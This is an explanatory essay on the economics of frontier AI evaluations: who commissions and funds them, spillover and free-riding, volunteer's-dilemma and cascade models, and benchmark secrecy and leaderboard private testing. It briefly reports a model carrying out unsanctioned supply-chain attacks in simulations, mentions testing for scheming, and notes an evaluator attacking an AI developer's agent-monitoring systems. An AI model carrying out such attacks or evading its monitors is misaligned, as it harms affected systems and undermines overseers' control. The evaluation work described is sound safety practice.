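# Who pays for AI capability evaluations and who benefits: free-riding, crowding and the value of private results

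## What an AI evaluation is, who orders it and who pays

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, evaluate their models before release, and a small number of outside bodies test them too. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, which safeguards to add and what to build next. Once a finding is public, a developer that spent nothing on it can often act on it as easily as the one that paid. As with any costly information, this raises the questions of who will pay for evaluations, who will wait for someone else to pay, and what the results are worth to each of them.

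A developer, or anyone else, commissions an evaluation by ordering and paying for it. The developer's own staff or a third-party evaluator may do the testing. A third-party evaluator is an organization outside the developer that tests its models.

### What an evaluation delivers

Whoever commissions an evaluation gets test items, a method for running them on the model, a score, and a judgement about what the score means. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how each part works. The UK government's AI Security Institute published the paper under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, which it used until February 2025.

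The items range from short questions to "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find something hidden in a target computer system. In these challenges the model works as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools instead of only answering. Some evaluations have no fixed items. In expert red-teaming, specialists test what harmful help they can get from a model. In a human uplift study, experimenters compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as web search.

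A model rarely shows its best performance on the first try, so evaluators vary the prompts, give the model tools, train it further on similar tasks or break its safeguards. They call these techniques elicitation. The institute conceded that it was a long way from being able to claim that it could get the best performance a determined user might get. Human experts or an automatic grader then score the output, and the evaluators compare the score with a baseline, which is how well people or other models do on the same tasks.

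Outside evaluators are most cautious about giving a judgement. In setting out its approach, the AI Safety Institute (2024) said that it did not aim to call any system safe, that its feedback came without warranty, and that it was not responsible for developers' release decisions. A developer therefore gets evidence from an evaluation but still has to decide for itself whether to release the system.

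### The cost of building a test and the cost of running it

Building an evaluation involves writing the items, checking the answers, collecting human baselines and setting up the software. The cost of this work is fixed, however many models are tested. Each model tested then adds the cost of computing, elicitation and graders' hours. If building costs *F* and each run costs *c*, testing *n* models costs *F* + *nc*, or *F*/*n* + *c* per model. As an invented example, suppose a test costs $1 million to build and $50,000 per run. A developer that builds it for a single model pays $1.05 million. If ten developers split the building cost and each test one model, each pays $150,000.

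Few figures are available for the cost of building an evaluation. *Funders*, the income disclosure of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, lists a $200,000 donation in January 2025 for the pilot of a new benchmark, a fixed set of items on which people can compare models. It also lists $70,000 in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark. Neither sum is the full price of a benchmark. Building one is not quite a one-off expense, since FrontierMath needed those paid improvements and OpenAI engaged Epoch to audit the benchmark's data in 2026. Cyber tests can cost more because some of the most realistic items are unpublished software flaws. Such flaws have other buyers, so an evaluator must either pay a market price for them or pay skilled people to find them.

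Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that running thorough and timely tests of new capabilities costs "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year". This is a rough estimate from a talk, and it predates the current generation of models. Testing is expensive because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, do better with more computing, so an evaluator who wants to know what a new model can do at its best has to pay for long runs. But the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year on the benchmarks Cottier looked at, though he was unsure that this would continue. Testing for a capability is therefore expensive when it is new but may be cheap a year later. Evaluators have begun to cut costs. For example, the AI Security Institute has released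 a tool that stops a test run once the estimate is precise enough.

Skilled labour is the other running cost. In describing its tiers of testing, the AI Security Institute allowed a few days for automated tests (one to two weeks with checking and reporting), one to two weeks for tests with manual work, and several weeks for full expert red-teaming. In March 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. People who can do this work are expensive to hire because AI companies want them too. Barnes, who founded METR, said in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that hiring was the main limit on its work, and that fundraising limited hiring, given what AI companies were offering.

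### Who pays

Developers run most of the AI evaluations that the public can see. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), covers 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a frontier model and how they tested it. It traces every evaluation cited in the cards to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, about seven per card, 68% were internal, leaving roughly 166 from outside. The same few third-party evaluators recur across developers, and some receive funding from developers whose models they help evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources and is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

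The method covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Tests that a developer runs but never puts in a card would make the internal share of 68% too low, while outside tests under non-disclosure agreements would make it too high if they leave no trace in a card. The study also counts evaluations rather than dollars, so an automated question set weighs as much as several weeks of red-teaming, and 68% does not measure the developers' share of spending.

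When a developer uses an outside evaluator, it may pay a fee. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes third-party assessment as a way to confirm a developer's evaluations or safety claims, and a developer may well find that worth paying for. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out one evaluator's terms. Apollo, which tests models for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend), generally asks for fair market value. It refuses work if payment depends on the outcome and, outside its evaluation contracts, takes no grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer do not take part in evaluating that developer.

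Apollo has other sources of money besides fees. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a recommended grant of $2,178,700. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It made the change because it saw demand for its evaluations growing fast and thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It has since had outside investors, and philanthropy still supports its governance and part of its research.

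Two nonprofits charge developers for a different reason: they want to avoid subsidising private companies with charitable money. Epoch AI aims for prices at least on par with those of industry consultants, and FAR.AI, a research organisation, charges for-profit developers market rates where practical. To limit its dependence on these developers, FAR.AI caps income from them at 10% of its total revenue, according to *We are committed to transparency*. The cap protects its independence but also makes the amount of paid testing it can do depend on its fundraising, since FAR.AI must find at least $9 million elsewhere for every $1 million it receives from developers.

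The case against fees is that they give the customer influence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Auditing* that when developers give outsiders access to non-public information, they usually do so under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially shape the timing, scope and publication of the work. They called for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

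Unlike Apollo, METR relies on donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. METR states that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies", though they do give it significant free use of their models. It also declines donations from employees of frontier AI companies, according to its *Why donate?*. This rule has tightened, since Barnes earlier described METR as open to such gifts within limits. She also wrote that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access as an example. The concern is fair, because even an evaluator funded by donations needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

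Donor funding has grown quickly. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, of which about $17 million was for METR. In August 2026 METR reported commitments of around $71 million over the preceding six months. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropy "unpredictable and insufficient" and therefore proposes that developers pay into a common fund. METR's funding counts slightly against that complaint but does not refute it, because METR is one evaluator and the complaint concerned the whole field.

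Public money appears to pay for government evaluations. The AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their public release, reports £66 million in funding per financial year, and its account of its resources mentions neither fees from developers nor a rule about charging them. Developers take part voluntarily. The institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives the collaboration two aims, to inform government and to help developers secure their systems, so the testing is a service to the companies as well as a check on them. One argument for public provision is that some tests need secret knowledge, which is why the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said that only governments can run evaluations on national-security matters. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has testing agreements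 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

A developer can also commission the creation of a test, not just a run of it. OpenAI engaged Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath in 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic engaged it for a small pilot of a new benchmark in 2024. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) treated who should develop tests as a separate question and considered four options: governments, governments with contractors, third parties on grants, or the AI companies. They noted that developing a test and conducting it can be hard to separate. The distinction still matters for the economics, because a test that one developer paid to build can later be used by others. In 2026, for example, Google DeepMind engaged Epoch to evaluate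 its mathematics system, the AI co-mathematician, on FrontierMath.

### Terms for who knows and who gains

A developer is *informed* if it knows an evaluation's result when it makes the decision the result bears on, and *uninformed* if it must decide without it. For example, METR spent three weeks evaluating Anthropic's internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, meaning that the evaluator had employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. Most third-party evaluators had tested models from outside. METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and Anthropic was informed because it could use these findings to repair its monitoring. A company designing similar monitoring in the same weeks was uninformed, though it might have inferred something from any changes it saw Anthropic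 make.

An *information externality* is a gain or loss that one party causes others by obtaining or using information, and that it does not take into account. Google DeepMind's gain from using FrontierMath is an example, unless OpenAI took its rivals' benefit into account when it engaged Epoch. Publishing a method for breaking one model's safeguards, by contrast, causes a loss to any developer whose model has the same weakness.

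*Spillover* is the share of a result's value that reaches a developer that did not commission the evaluation. Suppose knowing about the monitoring vulnerabilities was worth $10 million to Anthropic, and METR's published summary was worth $4 million to a rival with a comparable system. The spillover to that rival would be 40%. A developer that relies on spillover and lets others pay for evaluations is *free-riding*.

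*Crowding* happens when developers act on the same result and each gains less as more of them make the same choice. If test scores show that models can now do routine bookkeeping, and six companies launch bookkeeping agents, they split the same customers. *Testing congestion* happens earlier, when many developers need the same few testers and get delays or less thorough tests. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute said that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. Developers whose release dates coincide may each get a shorter testing window.

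### Hazard results and direction results

How much a developer loses when others learn its evaluation results depends on the kind of result. A hazard result concerns a danger that several developers share. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other systems rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. If the cause is a method of training agents that other companies also use, each of them can look for the behaviour and correct it. OpenAI's correction works just as well if Google DeepMind makes the same one. If the correction costs each developer $1 million and prevents an expected loss of $5 million, each is $4 million better off, whether two developers know of the problem or ten.

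A direction result concerns which product or line of research will be profitable. Suppose an evaluation reveals that models have become good enough for a new service, that the service will bring in a total of $30 million, and that each developer must spend $6 million to enter. A developer that enters alone makes a profit of $24 million. If two split the market evenly, each makes $9 million, and if five do, none makes a profit. With a sixth entrant, all six lose $1 million each. As with the hazard result, copying the information costs almost nothing and doesn't deprive anyone else of it. But each new entrant reduces the others' profits, because they compete for the same limited number of customers.

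These figures are invented, and the model would apply equally to oil prospecting or drug research. How steeply AI developers' gains fall in practice is an empirical question. The arithmetic also simplifies the hazard side somewhat. If customers prefer the safer product, a developer that alone knows of a danger can gain an edge by fixing it first, though it will lose that edge when its rivals catch up. Disclosure can also do damage if it reaches attackers before the danger is fixed. FAR.AI's publication rule in *We are committed to transparency* is similar. FAR.AI may withhold a finding to prevent a clear safety harm, such as disclosing an unpatched vulnerability, but not to spare a company competitive harm.

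A single score can also be both kinds of result. A high score on a test of finding software flaws is evidence to every developer that its model may need tighter safeguards, and it is also evidence of a market for security tools. Which kind of result it is depends on the decision it informs. If a rival reads the score, it stays just as useful to the staff who set safeguards but may lose most of its value that day to the staff who choose the next product.

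## How other developers learn from an evaluation they did not pay for

A developer has four main ways to learn from an evaluation that another developer commissioned. It can read what the other developer publishes, run the same test on its own models, consult a leaderboard, or watch what the other developer does next. How much it learns depends partly on whether the finding is about one model or about models in general.

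### What carries over to another model

Suppose a test shows that OpenAI's newest model can plan a complicated cyberattack. Google DeepMind learns that the capability is achievable and that its own next model may well have it. It also learns that the test detects the capability, so it doesn't have to search for a test that works. If the testers got past a type of safeguard that both companies use, Google DeepMind has reason to check its own version.

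An evaluation score applies only to one version of one model, run with particular prompts, tools and computing power. A rival's model could score much higher or lower on the same test. The rival may save some or all of the cost of building the test, but it still has to pay to run the test on its own model.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), makes a similar distinction. It uses the term "model-independent information" for data and research that are not about a specific model but can help developers assess risks across several models.

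### Published system cards and reports

A developer usually publishes a system card when it releases the model, after it has already used the results to decide on the release. Its rivals only then start to read them. The delay may leave a rival exposed to a hazard for some extra weeks, but it can hurt the rival more when the results reveal a promising product, because the developer may already be selling it.

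Published results also omit much of what a reader would need to repeat a test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered 101,955 public results on 5,816 models and looked for a few basic settings, such as the limit on answer length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outside body had reported a result for the same model and benchmark, the outside records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none. The collection draws on leaderboards, testing software and volunteers' contributions, so it may have missed settings that developers mention only in the text of a system card.

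Without the settings, a rival that sees a surprising score can't easily tell whether the model is better or just had more help. A second measurement would help, but only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported scores on the same metric, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold.

Developers also leave things out deliberately. Companies that sign the European Commission's code promise to publish summaries of their safety reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. They may cut anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Rivals would most like to know exactly how a safeguard failed, but the developer has good reason to cut that detail. The AI Office,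 the EU body that oversees these models, receives the report itself, so it can know of a problem that other developers still have to discover.

### Relying on another model's assessment under the EU code

The EU Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The people who led the drafting assumed it would concern about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to a speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk that FAR.AI published.

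The chapter has an explicit rule on when a developer may use one model's assessment to save work on another. The developer may treat its new model as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, if the model compares well with a "safe reference model". To serve as a reference, a model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report.
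2. The developer that relies on it has "sufficient visibility" into its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The developer must then compare the two models. It must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from small increases that do not materially add to the risk. The developer must not know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk. It must also leave a wide safety margin for what it does not know about the reference model.

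The wording does not restrict references to a developer's own models, so the reference model can be a competitor's, but few developers are likely to know enough about one. A developer is presumed to have sufficient visibility only if it built the model or has all the information needed to carry out the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model). A system card provides far less than that. A competitor that releases its model's parameters comes closer, although the parameters alone may not be enough. In any other case, the developer would have to argue that it can see enough, and the less it can see, the larger the margin it must leave.

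A developer that qualifies does not have to get an independent external evaluation for that risk or publish a summary of its report. It still has to identify the risks and run the benchmarks. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. The rule gives little relief to a developer whose model scores clearly above every possible reference, so it mostly helps those behind the frontier. It also slightly reduces what others can learn, because developers need not publish summaries for models that qualify.

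### Shared tests, and why evaluators withhold the questions

When an evaluator releases a whole test, other developers can run it the same day on their own models, with their own settings. Signatories of the EU code recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. Open-source software such as Inspect and Stanford University's HELM saves developers the work of building a system to run the tests.

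A published test becomes less reliable over time because its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models, whose scores then partly reflect memorization. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites GPT-4, which solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. A developer that adopts a public test late may therefore get a less reliable result than the one that used it first.

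Evaluators can protect a test by withholding its questions, but a rival then has to ask the evaluator to run it. The questions are also hard to keep secret, because an evaluator who tests a model through its developer's own service has to send them to that service, where the developer can record them. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions and answers secret while publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it works. They compare this with the face-recognition tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which keeps its test images secret but publishes its protocols and detailed results. With this approach, a rival can trust the scores and copy the idea of the test, but it has to write its own questions and so pays much of the building cost again.

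Withholding the questions also affects what developers work on. In Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, a developer that knows which tasks will count has reason to train its model for those alone. If it doesn't know, it does better to train for everything that might come up. This benefit fades as repeated rounds reveal the tasks. Suppose there are *N* possible tasks and the evaluator reveals *k* of them in each of *t* rounds. Performance on the tasks that matter to society then falls short of the best possible by at most

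4*B* × *kt* / (*kt* + *N*),

where *B* is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any one task. With 1,000 possible tasks and 10 revealed per round, this ceiling reaches half its maximum after 100 rounds. The actual loss could be much smaller, and the result assumes a developer that knows every possible task and starts with accurate beliefs about which ones matter. An evaluator can limit the loss by continuing to add new kinds of task.

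*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market to test whether withholding benchmark questions brings scores closer to what users get from a model. Six simulated developers divided their budgets between research, safety and product work over 40 rounds, while customers, investors and a regulator reacted to them. Withholding the questions for all 13 benchmarks, instead of making them public, narrowed the gap between score and user satisfaction on ten benchmarks and widened it on the three that tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

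The widening occurred because the hidden questions rewarded a different mix of skills from the public ones. On the clinical benchmark, they gave more credit for general reasoning, at which the simulated developers were strong, and less for medical knowledge. Scores rose, but users were no better served. When the hidden and public questions rewarded the same mix, the consistent pattern disappeared. Dave and colleagues built this difference into the simulation and did not test whether real benchmarks have it, so they offer the result as a hypothesis. If real benchmarks have it, a rival that sees another model's score on a withheld test could misjudge which skill that model has.

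### OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems

A developer that pays to create a test can keep an advantage even if its rivals can use the test too. OpenAI, for example, commissioned Epoch AI to develop the FrontierMath test. In January 2025 Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch held back. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material it could access. Epoch also said that it should have been more open about the arrangement.

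Access can help even a developer that keeps such a promise. Its staff can see which kinds of mathematics the model fails at, find errors in the answer key and choose between versions of the model. A rival that pays Epoch for a run may get only a score, but it still benefits from OpenAI's spending, as Google DeepMind did in 2026.

A high score by an OpenAI model could come from better mathematical ability, familiarity with the problems, or both. Researchers could estimate how much, if at all, OpenAI's access improved its results by comparing the model's scores on the problems OpenAI could see with its scores on the ones Epoch held back, after allowing for differences in difficulty.

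### Leaderboards and private testing on Chatbot Arena

A leaderboard lets every developer compare its models with those of its rivals quickly and for free. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user submits a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a rating for each model. Other developers learn which models users like, but not how the makers achieved those ratings.

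*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the ratings also left out a good deal of testing. The paper studied 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. A few developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had as many as 27 private versions on the site in a single month before it released its Llama 4 models. The version on the leaderboard was also not necessarily the one the public could use.

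Picking the best of many scores inflates the rating even if no version is better than the others. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will then be about 20 points too high on average. In practice some versions are better than others, so a developer that tests many gains partly from finding a better one and partly from luck. Other developers see only the one published rating and can't tell how much of it is due to luck.

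The favoured developers, a few large companies, also got a disproportionate share of the prompts and votes that volunteers had supplied for free. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the data on the site and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) received 29.7% between them. To measure how much this data helps, the researchers trained models on different amounts of it. Increasing Arena data from none to 70% of the training mix raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

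Several of the researchers disclosed that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The researchers estimated each provider's share of the data from the number of comparisons its models appeared in. Their experiment shows what a developer could gain from the data, but not what Google or OpenAI did with it. The operator disputed the study's analysis and defended private testing as a way for developers to find the version that users like best. That is a fair reason to allow private tests, but not to hide the scores. Singh and colleagues accepted that private testing has valid uses, but asked the operator to publish every score and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time.

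These figures describe the site up to April 2025. More recently, Dave and colleagues raised a different concern that charging for submissions could favour developers with larger budgets, and they named Arena.

### What a rival can infer from actions

A developer may reveal something about an evaluation result before publishing anything, for example by delaying a release, adding a safeguard or dropping a line of research. Rivals can notice some of these changes within days, but they have to guess the reason. A delay could mean that the model failed a safety test or that the company was short of computing power.

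Even when the reason for an action is clear, the action reveals less than the result behind it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a model in which people decide one after another. To apply it to AI, suppose that several developers must decide in turn whether to add a costly safeguard. Before any testing, there is a 50% chance that the safeguard is worth having. Each developer runs a private test that is right 70% of the time. Developers can see what earlier developers decided, but not their test results.

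The first developer follows its test result. The second makes the same choice if its own test gives the same result. If the results differ, they cancel out and it tosses a coin. If both developers add the safeguard, the third can infer that the first test was favourable and that the second probably was. Even if the third developer's own test is unfavourable, the chance that the safeguard is worth having is still about 57%, so it adds the safeguard anyway. It would have done the same after a favourable test, so the fourth developer learns nothing from its decision. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every developer after it.

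Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an information cascade: people make the same choice regardless of their own evidence. A whole industry could adopt a safeguard on the strength of two tests, or of one test and a coin toss. With these invented numbers, the developers settle on the wrong choice about a quarter of the time. If they had published their results, the majority of the first 11 tests would have been right about 92% of the time, and further tests would have raised that figure. Testing costs the same either way, but in a cascade no one else learns the later developers' results.

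A cascade is also easy to break. In this example, if someone published one unfavourable result after the first two decisions, the next developer whose own test was unfavourable would act on that test rather than copy the earlier decisions. A published evaluation can therefore be worth far more to an industry than one more imitated decision.

Better private tests do not always make up for unpublished results. *Value of Information in Social Learning* (Sato and Shimizu, 2026) showed that when people see only one another's actions, more informative private evidence can leave some of them worse off, because it can change how much the earlier actions reveal. If they could also see one another's evidence, better evidence would always help. In simple cases like the one above, with two possible test results and two possible choices, a more accurate test generally does no harm. Strong evidence can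 also end a mistaken cascade. If a tester gets past a safeguard, the developer has nearly conclusive evidence of a flaw and little reason to keep copying others. A failed attempt to get past it is weaker evidence that the safeguard works.

The evidence that people behave this way comes from outside AI. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites research on patients who turned down good kidneys because earlier patients had done so, and field experiments in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed others' mistakes against their own information. Frontier developers are fewer, and they can wait, test again or talk to one another, which could weaken a cascade. The basic model also assumes that a developer's gain does not depend on how many others make the same choice, which is reasonable for hazard results but not for direction results.

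## Why developers wait for someone else to pay

A developer that can learn from a rival's evaluation saves money by letting the rival pay. But the rival may be waiting too, and then neither learns anything. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes this kind of situation as a game in which one volunteer is enough to provide something everyone wants, but each player would prefer someone else to volunteer. The paper is about social behaviour in general, so applying the game to AI developers is an inference. The best field evidence comes from oil companies.

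### The commissioning game

Suppose *N* developers want the answer to the same question, such as whether a common way of training agents makes them attack systems they were told to leave alone. Each developer gains *v* from knowing the answer. An evaluation that settles the question costs *c*, which is less than *v*, and its result becomes fully public. Each developer decides whether to pay for the evaluation without knowing what the others will do.

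A developer that commissions the evaluation gets *v* − *c* for certain. A developer that waits gets *v* if at least one other developer commissions it, and nothing if none does. Its best choice therefore depends on the others: it should wait if someone else is going to pay, and pay if nobody is. One developer could always pay while the rest wait, but nothing in the game settles which one. If the developers are alike and have no agreement, the natural solution is for each to commission with the same probability *p*, at which paying and waiting are equally good:

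*v* − *c* = *v* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1)]

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the others pays. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − (*c*/*v*)^(1/(*N* − 1))

The probability can represent each developer's uncertainty about its rivals' budgets and priorities, so this makes sense even if developers don't decide at random.

Suppose an evaluation costs $1 million and its result is worth $4 million to each developer. With two developers, each pays with a probability of 0.75, and the evaluation goes undone 6% of the time. With five, that probability falls to 0.29 and the evaluation goes undone 18% of the time. With ten, it goes undone 21% of the time. Adding developers makes it less likely that anyone pays, because each relies more on the others. The chance that nobody pays never rises above 25%, which is the cost divided by the value to each developer (*c*/*v*).

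Each of the five developers expects to gain $3 million after costs, the same as it would get by paying for the test itself. So on average it gains nothing from having four rivals that might pay. If the five could agree that one of them would pay, they would gain $19 million between them instead of $15 million. About $3.4 million of the difference comes from the times when nobody tests, and the other $0.6 million from the times when two or more pay for the same answer, which happens 46% of the time.

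The ratio of value to cost matters more than the number of developers. If a $1 million test is worth $20 million to each of the five developers, it goes undone only 2% of the time, and on average 2.6 developers pay for it. If it is worth $1.25 million to each, it goes undone 76% of the time, even though it is worth $6.25 million to the five together. If it is worth less than $1 million to each, nobody ever pays. Hendricks and Kovenock (1989), in *Asymmetric Information, Information Externalities, and Efficiency*, reached a similar conclusion in a model of oil exploration, in which companies drill too much where they expect a sizeable pool of oil and too little where they don't.

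Donors and governments also pay for evaluations, which gives developers another reason to wait. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an outside body will run the $1 million test and publish the result. If the five developers each still value the answer at $4 million, each has only a 16% chance of paying for the test, and it goes undone 21% of the time. That is slightly worse than the 18% without the outside body, because the developers cut back by more than the outside body adds. In this example, the outside body would have to be more than about 82% likely to run the test to reduce the chance that it goes undone.

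People do not follow the formula closely. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which subjects played the game once, in groups of 3 to about 100. Raising the cost of volunteering reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups, and volunteering did not fall steadily as groups grew. Companies with budgets and analysts may calculate more carefully, but the percentages above illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

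### How much leaks to those who wait

In the game so far, a developer that waits learns as much as the one that pays. In practice the payer usually learns more, because published reports omit settings and details of failures. Let *s* be the spillover, so that a developer that waits gains *s* × *v* when someone else pays. Paying and waiting are then equally good when

*v* − *c* = *s* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1)]

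With five developers, a value of $4 million and a cost of $1 million, the results are:

| Spillover | Chance that each developer pays | Chance that the test goes undone | Average number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.29 | 18% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 11% | 1.8 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 75% or less | 1 | 0% | 5 |

At a spillover of 80%, a developer that waits can gain at most $3.2 million, barely more than the $3 million it gets by paying, so it will wait only if it is nearly certain that someone else will pay. At 75% or less, waiting can't beat paying, so all five developers pay for the same test. Secrecy therefore causes duplication, while leakage causes gaps in testing because developers wait for one another to pay.

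Each developer expects a net $3 million in every row, so the industry as a whole does equally well in each. But the public may care a great deal about the difference. If an undetected danger would also harm people outside the industry, it may be worth spending an extra $4 million on repeated tests to be sure of detecting it.

All five developers pay for a test only if the spillover is at most 1 − *c*/*v*, so the threshold depends on the test's cost. If a test costs $100,000, they all pay as long as the spillover is 97.5% or less. If it costs $3 million, the spillover must be 25% or less. Expensive tests are therefore the most likely to go undone. On Cottier's figures, testing for a capability gets cheaper quickly, so tests should go undone most often when the capability is new.

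### Waiting for a rival's result

A developer can also put off an evaluation for a month to see whether a rival publishes first. Economists call this a war of attrition, because each side hopes to outlast the other and both lose from the delay.

Suppose again that a fully public result is worth $4 million to each of two developers and the test costs $1 million, and that each month of delay reduces a developer's eventual gain by 1%. Waiting a month then costs a developer about $30,000, but saves it $1 million if its rival pays in the meantime. Waiting is therefore as good as paying if there is a 3% chance that the rival will pay that month. If each developer pays with that probability every month, there is an 83% chance that neither has paid after three months, and a 48% chance after a year.

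If each month of delay takes off 10% instead, each developer has a one-in-three chance of paying each month, and the chance that neither has paid after three months falls to 9%. Developers lose a lot by waiting when a release date is close or when customers already use a model that may be dangerous. They lose much less by putting off research on a danger that may appear in a model two years from now, so a war of attrition over that research is likely to last longest.

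### Reading a result off someone else's behaviour

Grossman and Stiglitz argued in 1980 that traders in financial markets have no incentive to acquire information when prices fully reveal it, as Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) summarize in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*. Suppose that research on a company costs money and that the company's share price immediately reflects everything the researchers find. A trader who did no research can look at the price and trade just as well as one who did, so no trader pays for research. But if nobody does research, the price has nothing to reveal, and a trader could profit by doing some. Traders will therefore pay for research only if prices reveal it imperfectly.

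The counterpart in AI would be a developer whose rivals could infer its evaluation results from its next move, such as a delayed release or a new product line. A trader profits from research only while other traders don't know the findings, but in the commissioning game the developer that pays gets the full value of the answer however many others learn it. The argument about traders therefore applies more to direction results, where a developer profits from reaching a market before its rivals, than to hazard results.

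A developer that pays for an evaluation keeps some advantage because rivals can only partly infer the result from its actions. In the example with five developers, reducing spillover from 100% to 75% was enough to make all of them pay.

Learning from others does not always lead to too little research. In Pavan and colleagues' model, traders tend to respond too weakly to what they know because they ignore how their trades help others learn from the price. But they also ignore how errors in their information move the price for everyone else, which tends to make them respond too strongly. Traders may invest too little or too much in information, depending on the market.

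### Investing in better benchmarks

In the commissioning game, a test either exists or it doesn't. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in the working paper *The Benchmark Ceiling*, instead consider how much a producer will spend on making a benchmark informative, a quality they call validity. A question separates the best models most clearly when its difficulty is close to what those models can do, and less clearly if developers have trained on it or on something similar. A fixed benchmark therefore loses validity as models improve. Replacing its questions takes increasingly scarce experts, so Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost rises faster and faster as the questions get harder.

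Let *I* be the amount of investment, *B* the validity it produces, *V*(*B*) the value of that validity to society and *C*(*I*) the cost. Investment is at the best level for society when

*V*′(*B*) × ∂*B*/∂*I* = *C*′(*I*)

On the left is the value of the extra validity that a little more investment would bring, and on the right is what that investment would cost. A private producer captures only a share *α* of the value, between 0 and 1, so it stops investing when

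*α* × *V*′(*B*) × ∂*B*/∂*I* = *C*′(*I*)

Because *α* is less than 1, the producer spends too little. Suppose that spending *I* million dollars on a benchmark creates 8√*I* million dollars of value. Society does best if the producer spends $16 million. A producer that captures half of the value spends $4 million, and one that captures a quarter spends $1 million.

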